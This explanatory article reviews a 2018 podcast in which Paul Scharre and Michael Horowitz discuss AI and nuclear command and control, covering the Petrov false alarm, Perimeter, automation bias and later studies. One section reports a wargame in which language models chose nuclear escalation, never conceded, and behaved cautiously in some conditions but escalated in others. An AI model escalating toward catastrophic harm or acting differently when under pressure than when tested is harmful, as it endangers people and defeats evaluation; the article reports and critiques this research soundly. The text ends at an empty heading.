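# Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on AI and Nuclear Weapons: The 2018 Future of Life Institute Podcast

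## The episode and the nuclear systems it discusses

The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018) is a 51-minute podcast episode in which Ariel Conn interviewed two American defense analysts, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, about how artificial intelligence could affect the risk of nuclear war. Conn worked for the institute, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Much of the conversation is about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Some of it is about conventional war, because both guests thought that AI on the battlefield could make a nuclear crisis worse.

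Scharre had been an Army Ranger and then a Pentagon policy official. In 2018 he directed the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had recently published *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. Horowitz taught political science at the University of Pennsylvania and held an adjunct post at Scharre's think tank. He had written *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a book on how military innovations spread. In January 2018 the two had taken a draft paper on AI and nuclear weapons to a workshop, written with Alexander Velez-Green, another defense analyst. The podcast came between that draft and the finished version, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, dated December 2019. The paper supplies definitions and sources for much of what the guests mention only briefly on air.

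The episode came out on September 27, 2018, one day after the 35th anniversary of a Soviet false alarm that the duty officer Stanislav Petrov had refused to believe. Petrov had died the year before. The Future of Life Institute's *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (2018) records that his daughter accepted a $50,000 prize in his honor at a ceremony in New York on the anniversary, and that Conn attended. Conn opened the interview with Petrov's story and asked whether an automated system would have made the same decision.

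### The Petrov incident

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and software that detect missile launches and alert human operators. It can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by not reporting a real one (a missed attack). The Soviet system of 1983 had two layers. Radars around the country's edge could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. A new set of satellites named Oko ("eye") watched the American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that these satellites extended the warning to about 30 minutes.

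Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, commanded the satellite bunker south of Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983. He knew Oko's faults firsthand. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time at work fine-tuning Oko's programs, and the Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Shortly after midnight, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometers up. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in line when the alarm sounded. Oko's designers had chosen a grazing angle of view so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. High clouds over Montana would have made this precaution fail, because near the equinox they could reflect sunlight straight into the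 infrared sensors. This explanation is the three analysts' best guess, since they could only suppose that such clouds were there.

In the bunker a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch." Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest." Four more launches followed, and the message changed to "missile strike," a wording Scharre attached some importance to. Petrov had several reasons for doubt. His training had taught him to expect an overwhelming American first strike, and five missiles could do little damage. He also considered the system "raw," he told The Washington Post in *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). The radar operators had seen nothing, although their radars could not have seen a missile until some minutes after the satellites did. He even found it suspicious that the alert had passed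 all 28 or 29 of the required checks. Less than five minutes after the first siren, he decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction, though thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

How close the incident came to nuclear war is less certain than the anniversary speeches suggest. According to the BBC, retaliation would almost certainly have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack. But he was one link in a longer chain, and he said in the Washington Post interview that the reports had come so fast that an alert went to the general staff automatically, before he could judge it. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writes that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterward. A warning could lead the top leadership to issue a "preliminary command,"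 which prepared the forces for retaliation. If that plan held in 1983, a satellite alarm alone would probably not have led to a launch. The incident is therefore better evidence of how one well-informed person handled a false alarm than of how close the world came to nuclear war.

The United States also had false alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* documents false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980. Computer tests and worn-out chips produced the warnings, which triggered alert measures among American bomber and missile crews. Scharre observed that some people see this history as a run of luck and others as proof that the safeguards work. He thought the record was too short to settle the matter, and pointed out that it contains almost no evidence of how officers would respond to a false alarm during a crisis as heated as the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

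### What machines already did in 2018

Conn first asked whether nuclear forces used AI at all. Scharre replied that they had relied on automation for decades, and Horowitz added that they were already among the most automated military forces. A state considers using nuclear weapons when it thinks its existence is at stake, so it builds automation and redundancy into its nuclear systems to make its threats believable.

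Scharre began his survey with detection. Software picks out objects of interest in radar and satellite data, labels them and flags them for an operator, much as Oko's computers did for Petrov. The transmission of orders is also partly automated. The Soviet Union built rockets that would fly over its own territory and radio launch codes down to the missile forces. In 1968, the United States began using a system that sent coded orders to its forces in the field. A person had to start it, but Horowitz and colleagues note that once started, it could deliver the message even if an attack then destroyed the command centers.

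Retargeting is a less familiar example. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and the American ones were reportedly aimed at open ocean. Each side could reportedly retarget its whole missile force in 10 seconds. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that this speed made the gesture acceptable to both governments. They also report that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would revert to its wartime target in the United States. If so, the gesture offered no protection against an accidental Russian launch.

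Bombers rely on automation too, and a stealth bomber cannot stay in the air without it, though the crew controls the release of weapons. (Conn also asked about Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone. Neither guest took up the question.)

Scharre's summary was that people made every decision about using the weapons, but they relied on information that machines had gathered and filtered, and their orders went out partly through other machines. Software that gathers and interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides is called a decision-support system. If a machine cannot act until a person approves, there is a human in the loop. This is true even when the person has little to go on except what the machine displays. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong, can lead that person to approve an action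 without exercising judgment.

### Perimeter

The episode also discusses Perimeter, a reported Soviet system for retaliating if an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues base their description on interviews with former Soviet officers and later accounts, which differ in detail. The leadership would switch the system on during a crisis, and light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would check for communications with the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass from the leadership to duty officers in an underground bunker, so a human would still make the decision. Those officers could then fire command rockets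 that carried launch codes to the silos.

Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of this existed. Some said the military studied such a system, and may have developed it, but never put it into operation. These officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but left unclear how automated it was.

The subject returned to the news in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to describe work at a command bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, agrees that Russia has completed a large upgrade there but rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody had ever switched the system off. He also thinks the popular names are misleading, and says they refer to a general approach to command,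 with reserve posts and several channels of communication, an approach Russia by all indications still uses.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. Scharre's explanation was that they built it with their own leaders in mind. If Moscow had received a serious but ambiguous warning like Petrov's, leaders who expected to die in the first minutes of a real attack would have felt pressure to "use or lose" the arsenal. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because a real attack would still bring retaliation and a false alarm would pass. This explanation rests on the testimony of former officers, but it agrees well with Podvig's picture of a force that planned to ride out an attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a dead hand also makes it easier for an accident or an unauthorized act to end in catastrophe.

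### Stability and accidents

The Soviets worried about their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that is unsure of this ability is less able to treat a doubtful warning calmly and has more reason to act fast and let machines help. Horowitz's argument about weaker nuclear powers starts from this point.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. Scharre traced the idea to American strategists of the 1950s, who noticed that a Soviet first strike could destroy US bombers in Europe on their airfields, so in a crisis the Americans might feel compelled to send them off early. If the Soviets understood this, they had a reason to attack before the bombers left, which gave the Americans a reason to move even earlier. The economist Thomas Schelling described how one side may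 strike only to prevent an attack that the other would launch only for the same reason. War can therefore start even if neither side wants it. In Schelling's view, the balance is stable only if neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

The guests also drew on the political scientist Scott Sagan's always/never dilemma, the demand that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. They thought deterrence depended on both, since an enemy has to believe that a deliberate order will be carried out. Sagan considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. The 10-second retargeting illustrates the conflict because it helps a deliberate order succeed but also leaves less time between a mistake and a disaster. Scharre and Horowitz agreed that nuclear states were modernizing their arsenals mainly because components were aging.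 Scharre worried that these states would focus on "always" and put too little effort into "never."

When Conn asked about accidents, Horowitz distinguished technical accidents, in which something breaks, from miscalculation, which produces a conflict nobody meant to have. He placed unreliable algorithms, hacking and the opacity of AI systems largely in the first group. His division roughly matches the joint paper's distinction between accidental and inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation is an unintended escalatory act caused by malfunction, human error or loss of control. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that the actor doesn't realize crosses an adversary's red line.

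The match fails in Petrov's case. The satellites' error was technical, but a Soviet launch in response would have been a deliberate act by people who knew how grave it was and were wrong only about who had started the war. A technical fault can become a miscalculation when the person at the screen believes a false alarm.

### Where the guests agreed

Neither guest expected a state to automate the launch decision completely. Scharre found it very hard to imagine, and Horowitz expected countries to be very cautious with algorithms in this area, though he said he could be wrong. Both saw more danger in what surrounds the decision, such as early warning, or a crisis in which someone releases a fabricated video of a national leader. Scharre raised the video scenario, and Horowitz accepted that it was possible.

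They also agreed that AI could make nuclear forces safer. Scharre hoped it might give leaders a clearer view of an adversary's forces and intentions, and firmer control over their own forces. He recalled that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers had feared the Soviets would read the American military's mistakes as deliberate moves. Horowitz said that if faster processing makes decision-makers feel they have longer to think, they may decide under less stress. Scharre added that a leader with a few extra minutes can seek more information or call the other side on a hotline. In their paper, they also suggest that AI could improve the sorting of warning data and help communication networks repair themselves after an attack, though they concede that many of these benefits remain speculative.

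Conn closed by admitting that the three of them had never defined what AI in nuclear weapons would look like. This makes some of the discussion unclear, because "AI" covers two rather different technologies. In the paper, Horowitz and colleagues mostly mean software that follows if-then rules written by people. Nuclear forces have used such software for decades, and it does badly in situations its programmers did not foresee. The newer kind was machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. They judged it too immature for nuclear operations without human control, partly because an adversary could fool it with specially made inputs or corrupt its training data.

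## Scharre's case: operators who believe a false alarm

When Conn asked the guests what worried them, Scharre said that automation bias concerned him deeply. His argument applies even if no country automates a launch, because it starts with AI tools that only collect and sort information. As these tools become more complicated, their users understand less about how they reach their results. The tools are usually right, so their users lose the habit of doubting them. Then a tool reports an attack that is not happening, and the officer on duty believes it. Scharre thought this danger might go unnoticed because officials could correctly say that humans were in the loop. Horowitz described much the same accident, in which "future Petrovs" trust an automated warning too much. He thought training and doctrine mattered as much as the technology.

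Scharre explained the problem of opacity more fully in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. When older, rule-based software fails, engineers can read the code afterward and find the fault. A neural network's answer comes from a vast number of connections between artificial neurons, and nobody can yet trace most answers back to a cause. A language model will give a reason if asked, but it may not be the true one. Scharre said that AI whose workings people could really inspect would change his view considerably, but that it was a long way off.

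### Evidence that people trust machines too much

The military example Scharre uses most is the Patriot, an American air and missile defense system. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, operators had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot community, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question." Patriot operators now train on such scenarios.

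Two shootdowns are too few to show how often operators trust a machine too much, and misplaced trust was not the only cause. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, attribute the shootdowns to a mix of human and technical failures that left the operators without a full understanding of the system. Not fully understanding a system differs from automation bias, since a person can doubt a machine and still not know what it will do. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had manual control but misjudged how the plane's automation would respond.

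Experiments isolate the effect more cleanly. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), who gave some participants an automated aid that was very good but not perfect. These participants made more mistakes than people without it. They tended to miss problems the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when their training suggested that the plane was at risk. In an early warning center, the first kind of mistake could lead operators to miss an attack, and the second could lead them to report a false alarm as real.

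People can also trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, and that they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both made mistakes. The two sets of results are compatible if trust depends on what someone has seen a machine do. Petrov had seen Oko's faults, but an officer whose system has not failed in years has no such experience.

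In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result applies only loosely to warning officers. If it does apply, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting, and only deeper knowledge would help. The 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI.

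### The wording of a warning

Training is one remedy, and display design is another. Petrov's screen displayed "missile strike" when Oko had detected only flashes of infrared light. Horowitz and colleagues argue that displaying "flash" would have carried less risk of automation bias, because the operator would have seen only what the sensor had measured. An operator who reads "flash" has to work out what might have caused it, including sunlight on clouds, rather than decide whether to contradict the machine.

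Depp and Scharre apply the same idea to software that looks for signs of a missile being fueled. A report of "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong in the circumstances. They also ask whether operators should see the raw data or only the algorithm's conclusion. The more literal display slows the operator by adding a step when only minutes are available. Neither publication tests the two wordings on real operators, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

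### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

How much an officer should doubt an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. The numbers in the following example are invented and are not Scharre's. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the early warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. If *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

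| Invented case | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Peacetime, with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Crisis, with a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of attack | 999 | 100 | 91% |
| Peacetime, when two independent sensors must agree | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

The equipment and the screen are identical in the first and third rows, but an officer who dismisses the alarm is right 99 times in 100 in peacetime and wrong about 10 times in 11 in the crisis. This is why Scharre's point about the lack of data on false alarms in a crisis matters. An officer's record of correctly ignoring alarms in quiet years is weak evidence of what the same officer would do when ignoring one could well be a fatal mistake.

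The crisis figure also assumes that the officer has judged the danger correctly, and nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack on a particular day. If frightened officers put that chance at one in 1,000 when it is still one in a million, they will be 91% sure that an alarm is real when it is 99% likely to be false.

The calculation also applies to the dispute over near misses. Scharre counted at least two false missile-launch alerts on each side during the Cold War and just after it. If each of those four had carried a one-in-four chance of starting a war, all four would still have ended safely about a third of the time. The same record would fit a risk of one in a thousand per alert. People who think the safeguards work can also point to how the alarms were recognized as false, since Petrov had several separate reasons for doubt, but this supports their view only for situations like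 his.

A more direct reply to Scharre is that better sensors could reduce false alarms, and he and Horowitz acknowledge in their paper that advanced automation could do this. Cutting false alarms tenfold would make the world safer unless officers also became more than ten times as likely to believe the ones that remained. If they used to believe one false alarm in 20, they would have to believe more than half for the danger to grow. Automation bias would have to be very strong to cancel a gain of that size, though people also stop questioning a system that almost never gives a false alarm.

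Requiring two sensors to agree helps more (last row of the table) and raises the share of missed attacks only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Depp and Scharre say the United States already does this by confirming a possible attack with two independent methods, such as satellites and ground radars. They ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. The benefit depends on the two failing independently, and systems trained on the same data could make the same mistake at the same time. Waiting for the radars to confirm a satellite warning also takes time.

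### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program that could distort leaders' sense of the danger before any alarm sounded. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack." The program compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to show leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast, that VRYAN's indicators included American stocks of donated blood and the whereabouts of senior American leaders.

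The data were poor. In Scharre's account, the KGB judged its officers by the reports they brought in, so they filed reports even when there was nothing to find. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on a 1990 study by an American presidential advisory board, add that officers tended to send what fit the leadership's existing beliefs. The program turned these reports into figures that seemed to confirm the leaders' fears, which encouraged more reports of the same kind. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them readier to believe a quantitative analysis. Their fears peaked in November 1983 during Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise held less than two months after Petrov's false alarm. Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

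Soviet leaders had worried about American intentions since the late 1970s, so VRYAN did not create the war scare. It is also an imperfect example of automation bias, because the leaders believed a program whose output matched their existing fears. But in the terms of the worked example, the program raised their estimate of the chance of attack, which would have made a false alarm from the satellites much more convincing. The two systems' errors could have reinforced each other in this way even though neither system was connected to a launch button.

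### A system nobody can test

A modern VRYAN would have better software but the same lack of data. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, because none has happened. Analysts who write rules for a warning program do not know which signs to include, and a machine-learning system has no examples to learn from, so at best it could flag unusual activity. Even a correct observation could mislead, because a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to respond.

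Scharre based his side of the January 2025 CSIS debate on this problem. The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in nuclear command and control. He argued that AI might appear reliable in peacetime, win its users' trust and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. He compared this with self-driving cars, which engineers can test on the roads where they will operate. Even those cars have had fatal accidents during development, and nuclear forces cannot learn by having accidents.

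Sarah Mineiro, a space and defense specialist who had worked at the Pentagon, spoke for the motion. She would allow AI almost everywhere except in the automatic release of weapons, and said that missile-warning systems already used AI to process signals and assess threats. An intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. If software can identify it and work out its path sooner, the president has more of that time to think. Scharre agreed that extra time was valuable but doubted that leaders would gain much from a prediction they did not know whether to trust, which might add to the confusion. Mineiro said she had no easy answer when asked how to counter automation bias under time pressure, and called for more research.

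By the end, Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the debate format had required. Mineiro had admitted at the start that she was exaggerating a little for the sake of debate, and she did not want AI to draft nuclear responses. Scharre accepted software that recognizes mobile missile launchers in images, because people can check the result, but he rejected software that predicts a surprise attack, because nobody can check the prediction until it is too late. The discussant, Chris Andrews, used Scharre's own list of nuclear mishaps to argue against him. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Andrews suggested that an automated reminder would have helped. Scharre did not object to simple checks like that.

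In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Scharre whether one of today's language models, which know a good deal about strategy and what is at stake, might have reasoned as well as Petrov did. He said it might, but asked how reliably it would do so. This was a concession, because he had said in the debate that AI was terrible at adapting to new situations. That claim has become less accurate as models have improved. His point about testing has held up better. However capable a system is, if it gives a 70% chance of attack, nobody can check that figure, because there is no record of past attacks to compare it with.

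He also proposed that when an alarm sounds, officers could consult an AI system trained to generate arguments that the alarm is false. Its output might include explanations such as a loaded training tape, a research rocket launch or a failed sensor, and the officers could check each one. This would work against automation bias by giving officers reasons to doubt the alarm. It would also make a missed attack somewhat more likely, so it suits a country that is confident it could still retaliate.

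Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reporting that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control. The department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. This makes an AI-driven error inside the nuclear warning system less likely for now. But an AI error could still reach a president in a nuclear crisis through an intelligence report that AI helped to produce, without passing through any nuclear system.

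### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders did consult AI in such a crisis, the quality of its advice would matter as well as their trust in it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

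At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a random "accident" built into the game raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2's behavior is the result most relevant to Scharre's argument. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious, which resembles Scharre's warning about systems that seem safe until a crisis. However, Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

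The 95% figure needs more caution. Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, there were no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. The rules also favored escalation, because the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game outright. The result shows that these models would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded it, but gives little idea of how often they would recommend doing so to a real government. It also doesn't measure automation bias, since no human had to decide whether to take a model's advice.

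The study drew wide press coverage, and the military writer P. W. Singer objected to the attention. Singer (2026) argues in the AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that such studies depend on a leader who either hands the decision to a machine or asks one for advice and follows it. He considers both very unlikely. He writes that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to defer to AI even on a Supreme Court nomination, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He would rather researchers and funders focus on arms races, misperception and weapons that shorten the time for a decision.

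Singer's argument is persuasive about the launch order itself but weaker against Scharre, whose concern starts with an officer or analyst lower in the chain of command who accepts a machine's output and passes it on. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch could still act on that information, perhaps without knowing that software had shaped it. Singer also warns that AI can contribute to misperception, and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online.

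## Horowitz's case: insecure states and faster wars

Horowitz shared Scharre's concern about "future Petrovs," but he said more about why a state would want risky automation. He thought a state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has the most reason to let machines speed up or replace human decisions. He also thought AI was most likely to push such a state toward nuclear use by speeding up conventional wars, which would leave the losing side less time to think.

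Both claims assume that a technology's effect on a military depends on how the organization chooses to use it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Horowitz said that people like to describe how technology changes militaries and forget that organizations make this choice. Operating procedures, institutional history and bureaucratic priorities shape the choice, so two nuclear powers could buy the same software and use it very differently.

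### Why an insecure state would automate

American military leaders had said that they did not want autonomous systems armed with nuclear weapons. Horowitz thought they could take this position because they were confident that the United States could retaliate even if another country struck first. If a state without that confidence waited for a human decision, it might have no weapons left to fire or nobody left to give the order.

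The same reasoning applies to errors in early warning. Missing an attack matters less to a confident state, which can still retaliate afterward, than to an insecure one, which could lose its whole deterrent. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect insecure states to accept more false alarms and more risk in general. Such states might automate early warning to respond faster, let software choose some targets, or automate more of the launch process.

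Insecurity also depends on what rivals do. Horowitz described a chain in which China worries about the American arsenal, India about China's and Pakistan about India's. He thought these states mainly wanted to be sure they could retaliate, and that AI mattered where it affected that but was not "the star of the show." In his 2026 essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he suggests that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be more tempted by automation than states with safer arsenals, and calls this an empirical question.

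Perimeter, the best-known historical case, only partly fits the idea that weaker states automate first. The Soviet Union built it when its arsenal was roughly equal to the American one, but Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. The size of a state's arsenal is therefore a poor guide to how insecure it feels. But if insecurity is defined by what leaders fear, the claim can become circular, with automation taken as proof that they were afraid. Testing the claim requires separate evidence of their fears, such as the testimony of former Soviet officers.

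### Chinese fears of a missed attack

Chinese military writing provides some evidence of this kind. Horowitz and colleagues, citing the researcher Lora Saalman, report that Chinese officials fear they could not detect a sudden strike by weapons that give little warning. These officials worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms, while the opposite is true of American officials. Saalman's 2018 analysis covered 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization. The foundation adds that a 2020 Chinese text on military strategy treats rapid response and high alert as essential and hardly mentions false alarms.

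China is also developing the early warning it would need for a launch-on-warning posture, in which a state fires before incoming missiles land. According to another Jamestown Foundation analysis, this gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI to process warning data.

This supports Horowitz's account of how insecure states weigh the two errors, but it doesn't show that China would automate a launch, because people who write technical articles don't set nuclear policy. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that China joined the United States in 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to vaguer wording about human control of "relevant weapon systems."

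An insecure state can also protect or enlarge its arsenal. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report suggesting that a country could respond to instability caused by AI by hardening its missile silos. China is also expanding its arsenal, from roughly 600 warheads today to a projected 1,500 or so by 2035. A rich state can buy security in these ways, so Horowitz's prediction applies better to states that feel insecure and cannot afford to do so.

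Saalman's survey also covers India, where she finds that military AI is not strongly tied to nuclear weapons, and the United States, which publishes by far the most about nuclear uses of AI. This order does not match any ranking by insecurity, but it partly reflects how open each government is. Many of the American uses are also in maintenance, testing and stockpile management. Counting AI projects cannot settle Horowitz's claim about which states will take dangerous risks.

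### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence experts proposed automation for a state with a secure arsenal. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that Russian and Chinese modernization was shrinking the time an American president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and order it, so the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019) soon replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue."

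The two analysts who made the proposal reasoned much as Horowitz expected an insecure state to reason, although the proposal looks like a counterexample to his argument. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave the American command system too little time to respond. A country can therefore have plenty of survivable weapons and still doubt that anyone could order their use in time. The proposal was also theirs, not the government's. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions.

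States may also automate for reasons other than fear of the enemy. Horowitz adds in a 2026 essay that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and software cannot join a coup or refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime. An autocrat might automate to reduce the number of people he depends on to carry out a launch, but autocrats also dislike giving up control, including to machines. If distrust of soldiers is the stronger motive, a secure autocracy could automate more than an insecure democracy.

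### Automating in order to threaten

On the podcast, Horowitz treated automation mainly as a way to guarantee retaliation. He and his coauthors later considered that a state might also announce the automation to coerce an opponent. They compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A government would struggle to use automation this way because outsiders can't see its software, and so can't confirm that it has given up control.

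Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such a threat would work if people did believe it. Joshua Schwartz teaches international relations at Carnegie Mellon University. In their fictional scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants gave their views and then read another version, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning.

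In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed in that version that the automatic launch system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, about half of whom saw each form of the threat. Those who read the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled threat. They also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake over 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or support for more military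 spending or nuclear disarmament.

Participants given the automated version had read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, wording that may have exaggerated the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it, and the matching sentence about Putin, for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

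In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read the revised scenario. Each MP saw both explicit threats, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | No explicit nuclear threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
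| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of deliberate or accidental use, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. In a sample of this size, that is a difference of ten or eleven people.

This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, which they did not test in the experiment. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

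Much of the effect also came from making the nuclear threat explicit. In the first study, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. A government could get some of this benefit without giving any control to a machine.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss the practical obstacles in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article published that August. They say that a government would be very unlikely to show an enemy its source code and might bluff about having an automated system at all. They think a claim would be more believable from a state that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Even the possibility that the system existed might make an opponent more cautious. But participants in the experiment were told that the system was real and switched on, so a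 threat outside the experiment would probably have less effect.

The studies show that automating openly might bring some advantage, but they did not test whether any state would do it, because the participants were the targets of the threat. A leader would have to weigh that advantage against the risks of malfunction, hacking and losing control of a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to do so. They still recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike capabilities, which would remove one reason to automate but might not affect a state that wanted to coerce its neighbors.

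### Wars at machine speed

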